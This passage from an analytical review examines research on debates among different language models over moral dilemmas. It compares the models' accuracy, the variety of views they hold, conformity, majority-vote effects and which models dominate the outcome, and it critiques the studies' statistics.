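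Ki and colleagues compared debates between one pair of models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, with each model reflecting twice on its own answers, which took about as long. The two models averaged 71.0% after reflection and 71.6% after debate, before the judge intervened. The study had no same-model debates, so it can't show whether the debaters gained from debating a different model or just from getting a second opinion.

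Pairing models from different language groups made no visible difference. In the published results, the 16 pairs that combined two of the groups listed above averaged 76.2%, and the five pairs from within one group averaged 76.4%. Llama 3 and Gemma 2, both trained mainly on English, tied for the best score at 79.7%. Pairs that included Gemma 2 averaged 79.0%, and the others 75.2%. Gemma 2 was one of the stronger debaters, but the judge was also a Gemma model, which may have biased it toward Gemma 2's arguments.

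The researchers also measured parity, the accuracy for one group of countries divided by the accuracy for English-speaking countries. A value of 1 means the method is equally accurate for both. Average parity rose from 0.905 to 0.960 when the models received the custom, to 0.969 when they reflected alone, and to 0.972 when they debated. The best pair on this measure, Gemma 2 and Aya 23, reached 0.994. Random answers would also have a parity of about 1, so parity is useful only alongside accuracy.

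English-speaking countries still had the highest average accuracy. After debate, parity was lowest for Orthodox Europe (0.950), the African-Islamic group (0.952) and Catholic Europe (0.956), while West and South Asia reached 0.998. The remaining advantage therefore belongs more clearly to English-speaking countries than to the West as a whole. The paper states that both debaters answered correctly in only 19.1% of cases from Confucian countries, but by its own counts that is the share in which both were wrong. Both were right in 65.9%, close to the 68.0% for English-speaking countries.

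The models knew the custom, so the study tested whether they could apply a rule to a story. That ability is useful in a moral debate whose participants must follow a stated code, but it doesn't show that the debate represented the moral views of 75 countries.

### Pretrained-only, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

A pretrained-only model often gives more varied answers than the assistant a developer makes from it. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds on moral scenarios with two possible actions. A model was supposed to put all its probability on the accepted action in clear scenarios and divide it equally between the two actions in ambiguous ones. The tuned models did better on the clear scenarios, but the pretrained-only models did better on the ambiguous ones, where the tuned models put too much probability on one action.

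A model that answered at random would score perfectly on the ambiguous scenarios. In another test, models had to classify a given value, such as honesty, as supporting or opposing an action. The pretrained-only Llama 2 13B scored 49.7% with both answers weighted equally, no better than chance. Its tuned version scored 51.5%, so tuning made this model more certain but not much more accurate. The tuned version of ChatGPT scored 80.9%, compared with 56.6% for the untuned version.

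On surveys from different countries, the untuned models' answers were on average 11.5% closer to the human distribution than the tuned models' answers. Untuned models might therefore be useful for finding positions missing from the tuned models' answers. Using one as a debater is riskier, because it may not follow the rules or respond to the other agents.

Further tuning can also improve an instruction-following model. Ki and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 7B, one trained only on example answers and one also trained on human preferences. When the models were given the custom, the version also trained on preferences was 54.5% accurate, compared with 49.0% for the other.

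Models trained to reason at length before they answer may understand a dilemma better, but they may also agree with each other more. Step-by-step reasoning made the errors of Kohli's nine models more alike, although Kohli changed only the instructions, not the training. A designer could test the effect of the training by comparing a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was built from, because another company's ordinary model would differ in too many other ways.

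### How Modular Pluralism combines a main model with community models

Feng and colleagues produced variety by training several small models further on texts from different communities. They started with six copies of Mistral 7B and trained each on a different collection of news or social media posts from the left, centre or right of American politics. Each of these community models comments on a question separately, without reading the others' comments. A larger main model, such as ChatGPT, then uses the comments in one of three ways:

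1. To show a range of reasonable views, it summarises all the comments in one answer.
2. To represent a particular value or group, it chooses the most suitable comment and bases its answer on that.
3. To reproduce the spread of opinion in a population, it answers once after each comment, and the program averages the resulting probabilities.

For the third, if $d_i$ is the main model's distribution of answers after reading comment *i*, and $w_i$ is that community's share of the population, the result is

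$$d=\sum_i w_i d_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

Suppose three communities make up 30%, 40% and 30% of a population, and their comments lead the main model to call an action acceptable with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The combined probability, weighted by population, is 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.53. A debate that had to end in a single verdict would hide this division.

The summaries mentioned more of the values relevant to a situation than the main models' ordinary answers did. Averaged distributions also came closer to survey results from several countries. The improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, as one might expect from community models trained mainly on American sources. Adding a model trained on texts about Asian cultures reduced the distance from Japanese and Indian survey answers by an average of 5.2%, and adding one for African cultures reduced the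 distance from Nigerian and Kenyan answers by an average of 6.7%.

The main model still controls the result. On average, its summaries included only about half of the community models' comments, and about a third of the summary sentences contained material that none of those models had supplied. All six community models started from Mistral 7B, so they may all retain a bias it learned before the extra training. They probably differ more than six personas would, but less than six separately trained models.

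Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), for example, tests its own approach against all three ways of combining the models.

### Telling a different moral view from a lack of competence

An unusual model may disagree with the others because it gives more weight to loyalty or because it misread the story. Measures of variety such as stance entropy count both kinds of disagreement as diversity.

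In one version of the etiquette study, each debater could either comment on the other's answer or reflect on its own. InternLM, which scored 67.8% alone, scored about 70% after this step in the two pairs where it was listed first, but between 28% and 49% in the four pairs where it was listed second. A moral view wouldn't depend on list order, so the likely cause is a fault in the procedure or in how the model handled it. Across all 21 pairs, debaters finished in disagreement 27% of the time in this version and 19% in the ordinary one, so by that measure the version with the apparent fault would look more diverse.

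Models can also seem to complement each other because of their answering habits, such as a tendency to say yes or no. EXAONE 3 was right on 63.5% of the stories and Aya 23 on 65.8%, and at least one of them was right on 91.6%. If their errors had been independent, that last figure would have been 87.5%. But a program that always answered yes would have been right on 35.8% of the stories, and one that always answered no on 33.2%, so together they would cover 69% without using any information about any country.

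Several tests can distinguish between the two explanations. The figures below are invented and describe two models that disagree with the rest of the panel equally often on disputed cases.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with the panel on disputed cases | 30% | 30% |
| Disagrees with people on clear cases | 3% | 24% |
| Answers factual questions about the stories correctly | 98% | 81% |
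| Keeps its unusual verdict when the story is reworded | 88% | 52% |
| Reaches the right conclusion from a moral rule supplied in the prompt | 95% | 68% |

Model A probably has a different moral view, while Model B is probably unreliable. Model B kept the same verdict after rewording 52% of the time, and choosing at random between two verdicts would do so 50% of the time. This suggests that most of Model B's disagreement is random.

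The last test is especially informative. If the other models blame someone for breaking a promise and Model A does not, the designer can tell Model A to assume that breaking a promise is always wrong. If it then agrees with the others, it had understood the story but given the promise less weight. If it still misapplies the rule, it probably has a problem with reasoning or following instructions. The seven small models in the etiquette study misjudged 29% to 37% of the stories even when they were given the relevant custom, and a different moral outlook can't easily explain those errors.

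Consistency alone proves little, because a model that answers "not at fault" to everything will also give the same answer when a question is reworded. Rennard and colleagues included nonsensical statements, such as that drawing circles is much healthier than drawing triangles, to test whether models could be persuaded of anything. Their smallest Llama model's opinion shifted by 8.8 points on average after a fair debate and by 8.9 when its original opinion had a weak defender, so the quality of the defence made almost no difference. Such a model might add a new opinion in the first round but be of little use in the discussion.

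If only Americans choose the clear cases, a competent model that reflects another culture could fail them, and the designer would remove a difference that the roster was meant to include. When Llama spares more animals in Georgian, the designer should compare its choices with those of Georgian speakers and have one of them check the translation. If Georgians nearly always save the humans and the translation is sound, the model's choices probably don't represent a Georgian moral view.

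## What happened when different models debated moral questions

When Sela replaced one small model with seven different ones, the agents in a policy simulation spread their votes more widely. Whether this supports mixed-model debate depends on what the agents did and which same-model panel Sela compared them with.

### Seven models and two policy questions

The panels considered child welfare and housing. On child welfare, they could choose an intensive programme that supports families at home, placement outside the home, or ordinary practice with large caseloads. On housing, the options were strict rent control, looser zoning with incentives for builders, and public housing funded by new taxes. Sela expected the intensive programme to dominate because it offers each family more resources. No housing option has such an obvious advantage.

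Each run began with a debate among three agents called champions. Every champion argued for one option, criticised the other two and answered criticism of its own. Seven evaluators then read the whole debate and ranked the options. Three evaluators had personas that put security first, and the other four each prioritised a different value, namely risk tolerance, pragmatism, performance or simplicity. The evaluators never saw one another's rankings.

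In the same-model panels, all ten agents ran on Mistral-7B. In the mixed panels, each evaluator ran on a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each champion used the model assigned to its role. Sela ran 25 same-model and 35 mixed panels on each question, 120 in all.

The main measure, first-choice concentration, shows how far the evaluators cluster on one option. If the leading option gets *v* of *N* first choices and there are *K* options, it is

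$$C=\frac{v-N/K}{N-N/K}$$

A perfectly even split would score 0, and a unanimous vote scores 1.

| | Same-model panels | Mixed panels |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare: average concentration | 70.9% | 46.1% |
| Child welfare: winning option | Intensive programme in 25 of 25 | Intensive programme in 32 of 35 |
| Housing: average concentration | 46.0% | 22.9% |
| Housing: winning option | Public housing in 23 of 25 | Rent control in 15 of 35, public housing in 12, looser zoning in 3, ties in 5 |

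Mixing models lowered the leading option's average from 5.6 votes out of seven to 4.5 on child welfare, and from 4.5 to 3.4 on housing. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance, and Sela recommends using different models by default for panels of this kind.

### What seven random votes would look like

As with stance entropy, random votes would look varied. Seven voters choosing among three options can vote in 3⁷ = 2,187 ways, and counting the ways that produce each result gives its probability if votes are random.

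| Votes for the leading option | Concentration listed by Sela | Concentration by the printed formula | Probability with random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 20% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 35.7% | 40% | 38.4% |
| 5 | 57.1% | 60% | 11.5% |
| 6 | 78.6% | 80% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

The two middle columns differ because the paper's printed formula rounds *N*/*K* down from 7/3 to 2, while the listed values use 7/3, as does the formula above. The reported mean and standard deviation for the mixed housing panels fit the listed values.

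Random voters would have an expected concentration of 28.8%, calculated by multiplying each listed value by its probability and adding the results. The printed formula would give 33.6%. The mixed panels scored 22.9% on housing, which is lower than either figure, so a low score doesn't prove that the evaluators disagreed on principle.

A lower score isn't always better, either. If every housing evaluator always voted for the option its role chose most often, rent control would get four votes, looser zoning two and public housing one. The concentration would be 35.7%, so perfectly consistent evaluators would look more clustered than random ones.

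### Whether the roles explain the votes

How often each role repeated its choice is better evidence than concentration. The table covers the 35 mixed housing panels.

| Evaluator's main value | Model | Most common choice | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatism | Mistral-7B | Public housing | 91% |
| Performance | DeepSeek-R1-8B | Looser zoning | 74% |
| Risk tolerance | Mistral-NeMo | Looser zoning | 74% |
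| Security | Three different models | Rent control | 67% |
| Simplicity | Dolphin3-8B | Rent control | 49% |

Over 35 runs, a random voter would give about 42% of its votes to its most common choice. Most evaluators were clearly more consistent than that, so the spread on housing is not just noise. The simplicity evaluator, at 49%, might be an exception, since a random voter would reach that share about one time in eight.

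However, each role except security ran on only one model, so a role's consistency may come from its model rather than its persona. The pragmatist, the most consistent evaluator, ran on Mistral-7B, the model used for every role in the same-model panel. It chose public housing in 91% of the mixed runs, and public housing won 23 of the 25 all-Mistral runs. On child welfare, it chose the intensive programme 94% of the time, and that option won every all-Mistral run.

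The champions may have influenced the votes as well. On housing, the security champion always argued for rent control, the risk-taking champion for looser zoning and the pragmatic champion for public housing. Evaluators most often voted for the option defended by the champion who shared their values. They may have recognised which option followed from their values, or they may have liked arguments written from their own point of view. Sela acknowledges that the fixed pairing could have affected the result. The pairing can't explain the votes on child welfare, where the pragmatic champion defended ordinary practice and the pragmatic evaluator still chose the intensive programme.

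The three security evaluators allow a cleaner comparison between models because they were all assigned the same value. On child welfare, Gemma2-9B consistently voted for established methods, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguments about performance. Changing the model clearly changed the behaviour, but an evaluator that stops applying its assigned value adds variety without representing another moral view.

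Sela also had Claude Sonnet 4 judge how faithfully each evaluator reasoned from its value. The researcher had listed pairs of values that ought to conflict, such as security and risk tolerance. On both questions, the two sides disagreed and both reasoned faithfully in only 34.3% of these expected conflicts. (Giving the more faithful evaluators more weight reduced concentration on child welfare and increased it on housing.)

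### What the policy experiment leaves untested

All the same-model panels ran on Mistral-7B, so the experiment shows only that panels of seven different models were more varied than panels of Mistral agents. A panel of seven Gemma agents might have been as varied as the mixed panels. Sela had also tested the models beforehand and assigned each role to the model whose answers contained the most words typical of that role's value. In the same-model panels, Mistral had to play every role, including those that suited it badly. A fairer experiment would run a same-model panel on each of the seven models and rotate the models among the roles in the mixed panels.

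Every panel read a debate before voting. Sela attributes the remaining agreement on child welfare to the debate, partly because rewriting the options to sound more balanced left concentration at 48.6%. But evaluators may have favoured the intensive programme before reading the debate. Asking them to rank the options before and after the debate would distinguish between these explanations.

The housing result also varied a lot between runs, even though the roster, roles and question were the same in all 35. Two mixed runs picked at random had the same result only 31% of the time, compared with 84% for two all-Mistral runs. Sela counts the variety of winners as an improvement, and it is useful for showing that several policies are defensible, but it is a problem for anyone who runs the panel once and acts on the answer.

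### Five models and 1,000 self-driving-car dilemmas

The evaluators in the policy panels read a debate but did not discuss their votes. Todorov, Müller and colleagues had the voters themselves debate in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, a study that one of its authors has posted on a personal website. The voters were Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and a DeepSeek chat model. They judged 1,000 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, modeled on the Moral Machine, the online experiment that supplied the 40 million human answers in Jin and colleagues' study.

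The models first voted independently. If they disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds, speaking in random order. They were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas at the first vote and on 94.7% by the end. Some of this increase comes from the instructions, which told the models to aim to converge on the best answer and to expect discussion to continue until they reached consensus.

Initial agreement depended heavily on the subject. The models began with a unanimous vote on about 63% of the dilemmas that set more lives against fewer, but on only 21% of those about age. (The paper gives 26.9% and 9.6%. Its figures for the six subjects add up to 100%, however, so they must be shares of the 364 unanimous dilemmas.)

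To compare the models with people, Todorov and colleagues calculated a score for each preference. The score for humans over animals, for example, is the probability of sparing the humans minus the probability of sparing the animals, so sparing the humans in 80% of cases gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. They then averaged the absolute differences between the models' scores and people's scores over nine preferences. The average difference was 0.209 for all the first votes pooled and 0.315 for the groups' final decisions. The researchers conclude that debate moved the models away from human preferences by replacing graded judgments with simple rules such as "always save humans".

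One of the nine scores may have the wrong sign. According to the published figures, the models preferred to save people who were breaking traffic law. Yet in the example Todorov and colleagues print, four of the five models saved the law-abiding pedestrians and then persuaded the fifth. Reversing the sign would lower the two distances to about 0.13 and 0.24 but not change the increase between them.

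The size of the increase also depends on what the group is compared with. Before the debate, the five models' individual distances from people averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.11 for Qwen to 0.37 for Llama. Pooling their votes reduced the distance to 0.21 because some of their differences from people cancelled out. After the debate, the group was only 0.04 further from people than the average single model had been.

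### How a majority vote can produce the same extremes

Suppose four of the five models always spare the humans and the fifth always spares the animals. In the pooled votes, 80% favour the humans, which gives a score of 0.6. If each group instead reports only its majority verdict, it spares the humans every time and scores 1.0. The groups look much more extreme, although no model has changed its answer or read an argument.

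Todorov and colleagues' main comparison includes this effect because it sets pooled individual votes against single group decisions. Reporting the majority of the first votes would separate the effect of counting from the effect of discussion. They recorded every vote needed to calculate that majority but do not report it. Their published scores for each model allow a rough estimate. If a model's score is *s*, it chooses the favoured side with probability (1 + *s*)/2. The estimates in the fourth column assume that the five models vote independently. The people's scores and the group scores come from the published differences.

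| Preference | People | Pooled first votes | Majority of first votes (estimate) | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over animals | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| High social status over low | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Young over old | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Over these five preferences, the average distance from people is 0.10 for the pooled first votes, 0.24 for the estimated majority and 0.23 after debate. Reducing five votes to one verdict could therefore account for the whole increase. The majority estimates are probably too high, because the models were unanimous more often than independent voters would be. The true majority scores probably lie between the third and fourth columns.

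Groups of people would show the same effect. If 79% of people would spare the humans, the majority of five people chosen at random would do so about 94% of the time. Such groups would score 0.87, well above the population's 0.59. Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on decisions people made after discussion, which would be the natural comparison for a debate.

The debate, by contrast, cut the preference for people of high social status almost in half, from 0.33 to 0.18, whereas a majority vote would have strengthened it. The preference for fit people also weakened. Here discussion probably did change the models' judgments, and it made them less extreme. The distance from human judgments increased because people favour high status to some extent and the models came to favour it less. Perhaps ranking people by status is harder for an agent to defend than treating them equally.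 Testing this would require reading the arguments made just before agents changed their votes.

The result for status also shows why distance from human preferences is a doubtful measure of moral quality. Debate made the agents less willing to sacrifice a homeless person to save a doctor. Many people would welcome that change, but it moved the agents further from human preferences. Todorov and colleagues do not claim that the group decisions were morally worse than the individual ones.

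The study also didn't include debates between copies of the same model. Five copies of Llama might have become just as unanimous and moved just as far from people, in which case mixing models would have made no difference. Or the copies might have kept Llama's weak preference for humans over animals, which was 0.14 before the debate.

### Mixed groups compared with groups of copies

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, included the control that Todorov and colleagues lacked. They tested six models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, both in groups of six copies of the same model and in mixed groups with one copy of each. The agents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with 90 moral statements, such as that people in a survival situation have a duty to share their food equally with a stranger. Some statements tested willingness to accept harm for a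 greater good, and the rest tested concern for everyone's welfare, even when it requires personal sacrifice. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the researchers repeated every discussion 12 times, each time in a new random order.

The final ratings of the mixed groups differed from the pooled ratings that the same six models gave alone. The effect size was 0.42 on the statements about harm and 0.15 on those about general welfare, where 0 would mean no difference. The mixed groups also seemed to use the ends of the scale more. Among same-model groups, most effects were below 0.1, although one comparison for Llama reached 0.32.

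A designer can't predict a mixed group's moral position by averaging its members' positions. The largest shift in Erisken and colleagues' study occurred in a mixed group, but the size of the shift depended on the wording. When they reversed both the statements about harm and the rating scale, the difference between the mixed groups and the pooled single models disappeared.

The majority effect may also explain part of the larger shift in the mixed groups. If four models rate a statement at 2 and two rate it at 6, the average is 3.3. If the two then change their ratings to 2, the average falls to 2, and the group looks more extreme than its members did at the start. Six copies of one model start with ratings closer together, so agreement changes their average less. The researchers had chosen instructions under which most groups would agree by the fourth round, so the agreement is not a finding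 about the models.

They also had a language model label the reasons agents gave. According to those labels, agents in mixed groups cited the others' opinions as grounds for changing their answer in 30.7% of the relevant responses. In same-model groups, the figure ranged from 0.2% to 62.8%, depending on the model. Mixing models did not remove this kind of conformity, and some same-model groups showed far less of it.

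### When every model shifts in the same direction

A mixture of models can cancel the effect of discussion only if discussion moves those models in different directions. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found six models that all moved in the same direction in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They compared the ratings a model gave alone with the ratings that two or three copies of it gave privately after discussing a dilemma for six rounds. Ratings ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and a higher rating usually meant accepting harm to one person for the benefit of more people.

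The copies became more accepting in personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm another person directly, such as by pushing one person to save five. Their ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those about flipping a switch. The table shows the factor by which discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating.

| Model | Developer | Change in the odds of a higher rating |
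|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | × 5.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | Alibaba | × 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | × 2.2 |
| QwQ | Alibaba | × 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Alibaba | × 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | × 1.8 (significant only in groups of three) |

One of the printed discussions shows how such a shift can happen. In wartime, a parent must hand over one of two children to an enemy doctor for deadly experiments, or the doctor will take both. Two copies of a model discussed whether choosing one child would be acceptable. The first rated the choice 2 and the second rated it 3. The first then raised its rating to 4, the second went to 5, and both finished at 5. Each time, the agent praised the previous argument before going one point above the other's rating.

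If models from four developers all shift towards accepting the harm, a mixture of them will probably shift that way too. Discussion has added to the common bias *c* in the earlier error formula.

This is an inference, because each group in the experiment contained only copies of one model. In a mixed group, Gemma would read GPT-4.1's arguments instead of its own, and might answer them differently. Keshmirian and colleagues expect that a group's opening positions could strengthen or weaken the shift, but leave testing this to later research. The agreement among the six models is also less impressive because three of them come from Alibaba.

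The mixed debates about self-driving cars only weakly support the inference. The preference for saving more lives rose from 0.71 to 0.91, but a majority vote could have produced the same increase. Those dilemmas are also closer to the impersonal kind, in which the copies showed no significant shift.

The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds, while a model answering alone gave one argument and one rating. Some of the shift might therefore come from longer consideration rather than from the discussion itself. Having a single agent revise its own answer six times would show how much.

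The models may also have reached similar ratings for different reasons. According to the researchers' analysis, discussion made GPT-4.1 more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the best consequences, while QwQ came to favour the best outcome more generally. The evidence about motives is inconsistent, though, because the researchers write that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their table of results shows negative changes in impartiality for five of the six models.

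Whether the shift is a bias depends on one's moral theory. Human groups also become more willing to accept harm for a greater good after discussion, and a utilitarian could regard that shift as an improvement. To measure the effect of discussion, a designer needs the ratings from before it. Someone who saw only the final rating of 5 in the wartime case would not know that both agents began near the bottom of the scale.

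### How discussion reduces the variety of views

In Todorov and colleagues' study, most of the differences between agents running on different models disappeared during the debate. Before it, their scores for preferring humans to animals ranged from 0.14 for Llama to 1.00 for Grok. Afterwards, all five models scored between 0.95 and 1.00. On age, scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.57 before the debate and from 0.20 to 0.29 after it. Each score comes from a single model, so vote counting can't explain the convergence.

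Sela tried three ways of making the evaluators reconsider, and none of them preserved reasoned disagreement. When the evaluators read summaries of everyone's criticisms, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had supported before. They also abandoned their positions when they read only the criticism from an evaluator with an opposing value. When they reread only their own reasoning, no votes changed in ten runs.

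The main policy experiment avoided this problem by keeping the evaluators apart. The lower concentration therefore shows that different models spread their votes after reading the same debate, but not that they would stay spread out if they debated one another. Sela thinks the all-or-nothing reaction is typical of small models and that frontier models can consider an objection and reject it.

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of creative writing, measured the loss of variety in another way, by repeating the whole debate. Five copies of a model discussed a task for two rounds, and the model then chose the best response. The researchers compared the final responses from five separate sessions, scoring them from 1 (all have the same meaning) to 5 (completely different). These are the results for argumentative essays, the task most like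 moral debate.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.52 | 1.71 |
| Five agents without debate | 1.54 | 1.72 |
| Five agents with debate | 1.47 | 1.68 |
| Debate with different personas | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| Debate with different ways of thinking and selected readers | 2.24 | 1.92 |

Ordinary debate reduced variety only slightly on the essays, by about as much as the score varied between repetitions. But the result was consistent across four kinds of task and two models. Debate produced less variety than choosing among answers that had not been discussed in seven of eight comparisons, and the same amount in the other. Debate also improved the responses, according to a language model whose preferences matched the majority of human judges 81% of the time, so the loss of variety was partly a trade-off for better writing.

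The last row of the table combines two changes. Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a fixed way of thinking, such as logical analysis or reasoning by analogy, and repeated that instruction in every round. Each agent also read only the two responses least like its own, so that it did not face the whole majority at once. In a test on scientific ideas, the variety score was 3.04 when agents read the least similar responses, 2.88 when they read two at random and 2.75 when they read the most similar.

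These gains came from copies of one model, so a designer can get some of the variety expected from mixing models by changing the agents' instructions and choosing which agents read each other's responses. But this variety may be of a different kind. An agent told to reason by analogy may produce an unusual argument for the same moral conclusion, and the score would count that as a new response.

In *Heterogeneous Debate Engine*, a paper on teaching ethics, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) describe simulated debates that decay into repeated agreement or circular argument. To prevent this, each agent in their system retrieves material that keeps it faithful to its moral doctrine, and it also estimates its opponent's strategy. Sela cites this work as evidence that using different architectures prevents such decay. But a Kantian agent and a utilitarian agent could both work this way while running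 on the same underlying model, so the remedy doesn't require mixing models.

A designer can combine the two approaches by letting agents running on different models read selected arguments and then vote separately. For the housing question, the evaluator most in favour of rent control might read the best case for looser zoning without learning how many others supported it. If the evaluator then changed its vote, the size of the majority could not have been the reason.

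## Which models decide the result of a mixed debate

Some models had far more influence than others in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, although each had one seat. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 1,000 Reddit dilemmas, answering simultaneously in each round, Gemini changed its opening verdict in 412 debates and GPT-4.1 in six.

The researchers also paired both models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives percentages of all 1,000 dilemmas.

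| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its opening verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | Claude 28.2, GPT-4.1 3.1 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 | Claude 34.1, Gemini 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | GPT-4.1 0.6, Gemini 41.2 |

(The published outcomes for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

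When GPT-4.1 reached a late agreement with another model, the two usually settled on GPT-4.1's opening verdict. It reached a late agreement with Claude in 245 debates but changed its verdict in only 31, so at least 214 of those agreements (87%) were on its opening verdict. With Gemini, at least 284 of 290 (98%) were. In debates between Claude and Gemini, each adopted the other's verdict about equally often.

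GPT-4.1 moved the verdicts toward blaming only the other party. In the first round, it gave that verdict in 79% of dilemmas when debating Claude and 85% when debating Gemini. Claude gave it in about 55% and Gemini in about 51%, while Gemini blamed only the writer in about a third. When debates with GPT-4.1 began in disagreement, Gemini's most common change was from blaming the writer to blaming the other party, and Claude's was from blaming both to blaming only the other party.

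If GPT-4.1 clears the writer of blame because it is biased toward the storyteller's account, debate spread that bias to models that had less of it. Combining the models' votes from before the debate would have reduced the bias's effect. But Reddit commenters were divided on these dilemmas, so the verdicts alone aren't enough to show that GPT-4.1 was wrong.

### What the inertia and conformity estimates mean

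Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted their statistical model to the simultaneous and sequential debates together to separate inertia from conformity. In the model, α represents inertia, γ_prev represents conformity to verdicts from earlier rounds, and γ_within represents conformity to verdicts from the current round. GPT-4.1's inertia adds 2.12 to a verdict's score, which multiplies the odds of that verdict by about 8.3.

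Suppose that a model finds two verdicts equally likely apart from these effects, and that its only opponent disagreed with it in round 1. In round 2, it keeps its verdict with probability

$$P(\text{keep})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha-\gamma_{\text{prev}}-\gamma_{\text{within}})}}$$

The last term applies only if the opponent speaks first in round 2 and repeats the opposing verdict. For GPT-4.1, the difference in scores is 2.12 − 0.26 = 1.86 without that term, which gives a probability of 0.87. With it, the difference is 1.86 − 2.22 = −0.36, and the probability falls to 0.41.

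| Model | α | γ_prev | γ_within | Keeps its verdict when both answer at once | Keeps it after the opponent has just repeated the other verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.29 | −0.13 | −0.70 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The probabilities are calculated by counting only the opponent's verdicts towards conformity. Sachdeva and van Nuenen define conformity as a response to other agents, but they don't specify whether the count of earlier verdicts also includes the model's own. If it does, the probabilities become 0.89 and 0.48 for GPT-4.1 and 0.81 in both cases for Claude. Either way, GPT-4.1 depends heavily on who speaks first and Claude hardly at all. A more complex version of the statistical model fitted the data better and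 changed the size of the estimates, but the differences between the AI models largely remained.

Repetition can also have an effect, because the count covers all previous rounds. If an opponent has given the same verdict three times, Claude's probability of keeping its own in round 4 is 0.58, compared with 0.75 in round 2. GPT-4.1's falls only from 0.87 to 0.79. An agent could therefore win Claude over without improving its argument. (This effect disappears if the count includes Claude's own verdicts and Claude has repeated them just as often.)

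The estimates explain only part of GPT-4.1's success. In a simultaneous second round, the chance that Claude alone switches is 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.22, and the chance that GPT-4.1 alone switches is 0.13 × 0.75 = 0.10. GPT-4.1 would then prevail in about 68% of the debates that this round settles, well below the 87% in the actual debates. GPT-4.1 was probably rarely equally likely to give either verdict, since it had usually opened with the one it strongly preferred.

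### Speaking order

In the first round, GPT-4.1 disagreed with Claude on 34% of the dilemmas when it couldn't see Claude's verdict, but on only about 10% when it could. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have adopted Claude's verdict in roughly 70% of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. But when both models gave their first verdicts simultaneously, GPT-4.1 later changed its verdict in only 9% of disagreements, though it had up to three more rounds.

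Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 in about 40% of first rounds when it could see GPT-4.1's answer, compared with 66% when it could not, so seeing the answer may have made Claude more likely to contradict it. Claude's within-round conformity of 0.03 suggests that verdicts given just before its own had no effect on it, but this estimate averages over different opponents and rounds, so opposite effects can cancel out.

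With all three models in the debate, speaking order had less predictable effects. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of debates ended with blame on only the other party. When Claude spoke second instead, GPT-4.1's advantage disappeared. A designer who uses one fixed order may therefore mistake the effect of speaking position for the effect of a model. Using all six possible orders equally often gives each model the same number of turns in each position.

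Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and all their models are now old. DeepSeek's results also show that a firm model doesn't necessarily conform when it speaks second. The ranking of these models is therefore less useful to a designer than the method of measuring their influence.

### Better reasons or stubbornness?

A model may keep its verdict because it has the better argument or because it doesn't respond to arguments at all, and the number of revisions doesn't show which.

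The difference between GPT-4.1's two reactions to Claude suggests that reasons were not decisive. GPT-4.1 had just read Claude's opening verdict and explanation both when it answered second in round 1 and when it answered simultaneously in round 2, but in round 2 it had already given an answer of its own. If Claude's reasons deserved agreement when GPT-4.1 answered second, they probably also did in many of the simultaneous debates.

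How often GPT-4.1 revised its verdict also depended on its instructions. When the researchers changed the instructions to make consensus as important as correctness, it revised much more often on the same dilemmas, though still less than the other two models. The share of its debates with Gemini that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%.

Frequent revision doesn't show that a model responds to reasons either. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict more often than any other model in the study, in up to 45% of dilemmas, but it failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31%, roughly twice as often as the 70-billion-parameter version. It had changed its verdict in about a fifth of these failed debates.

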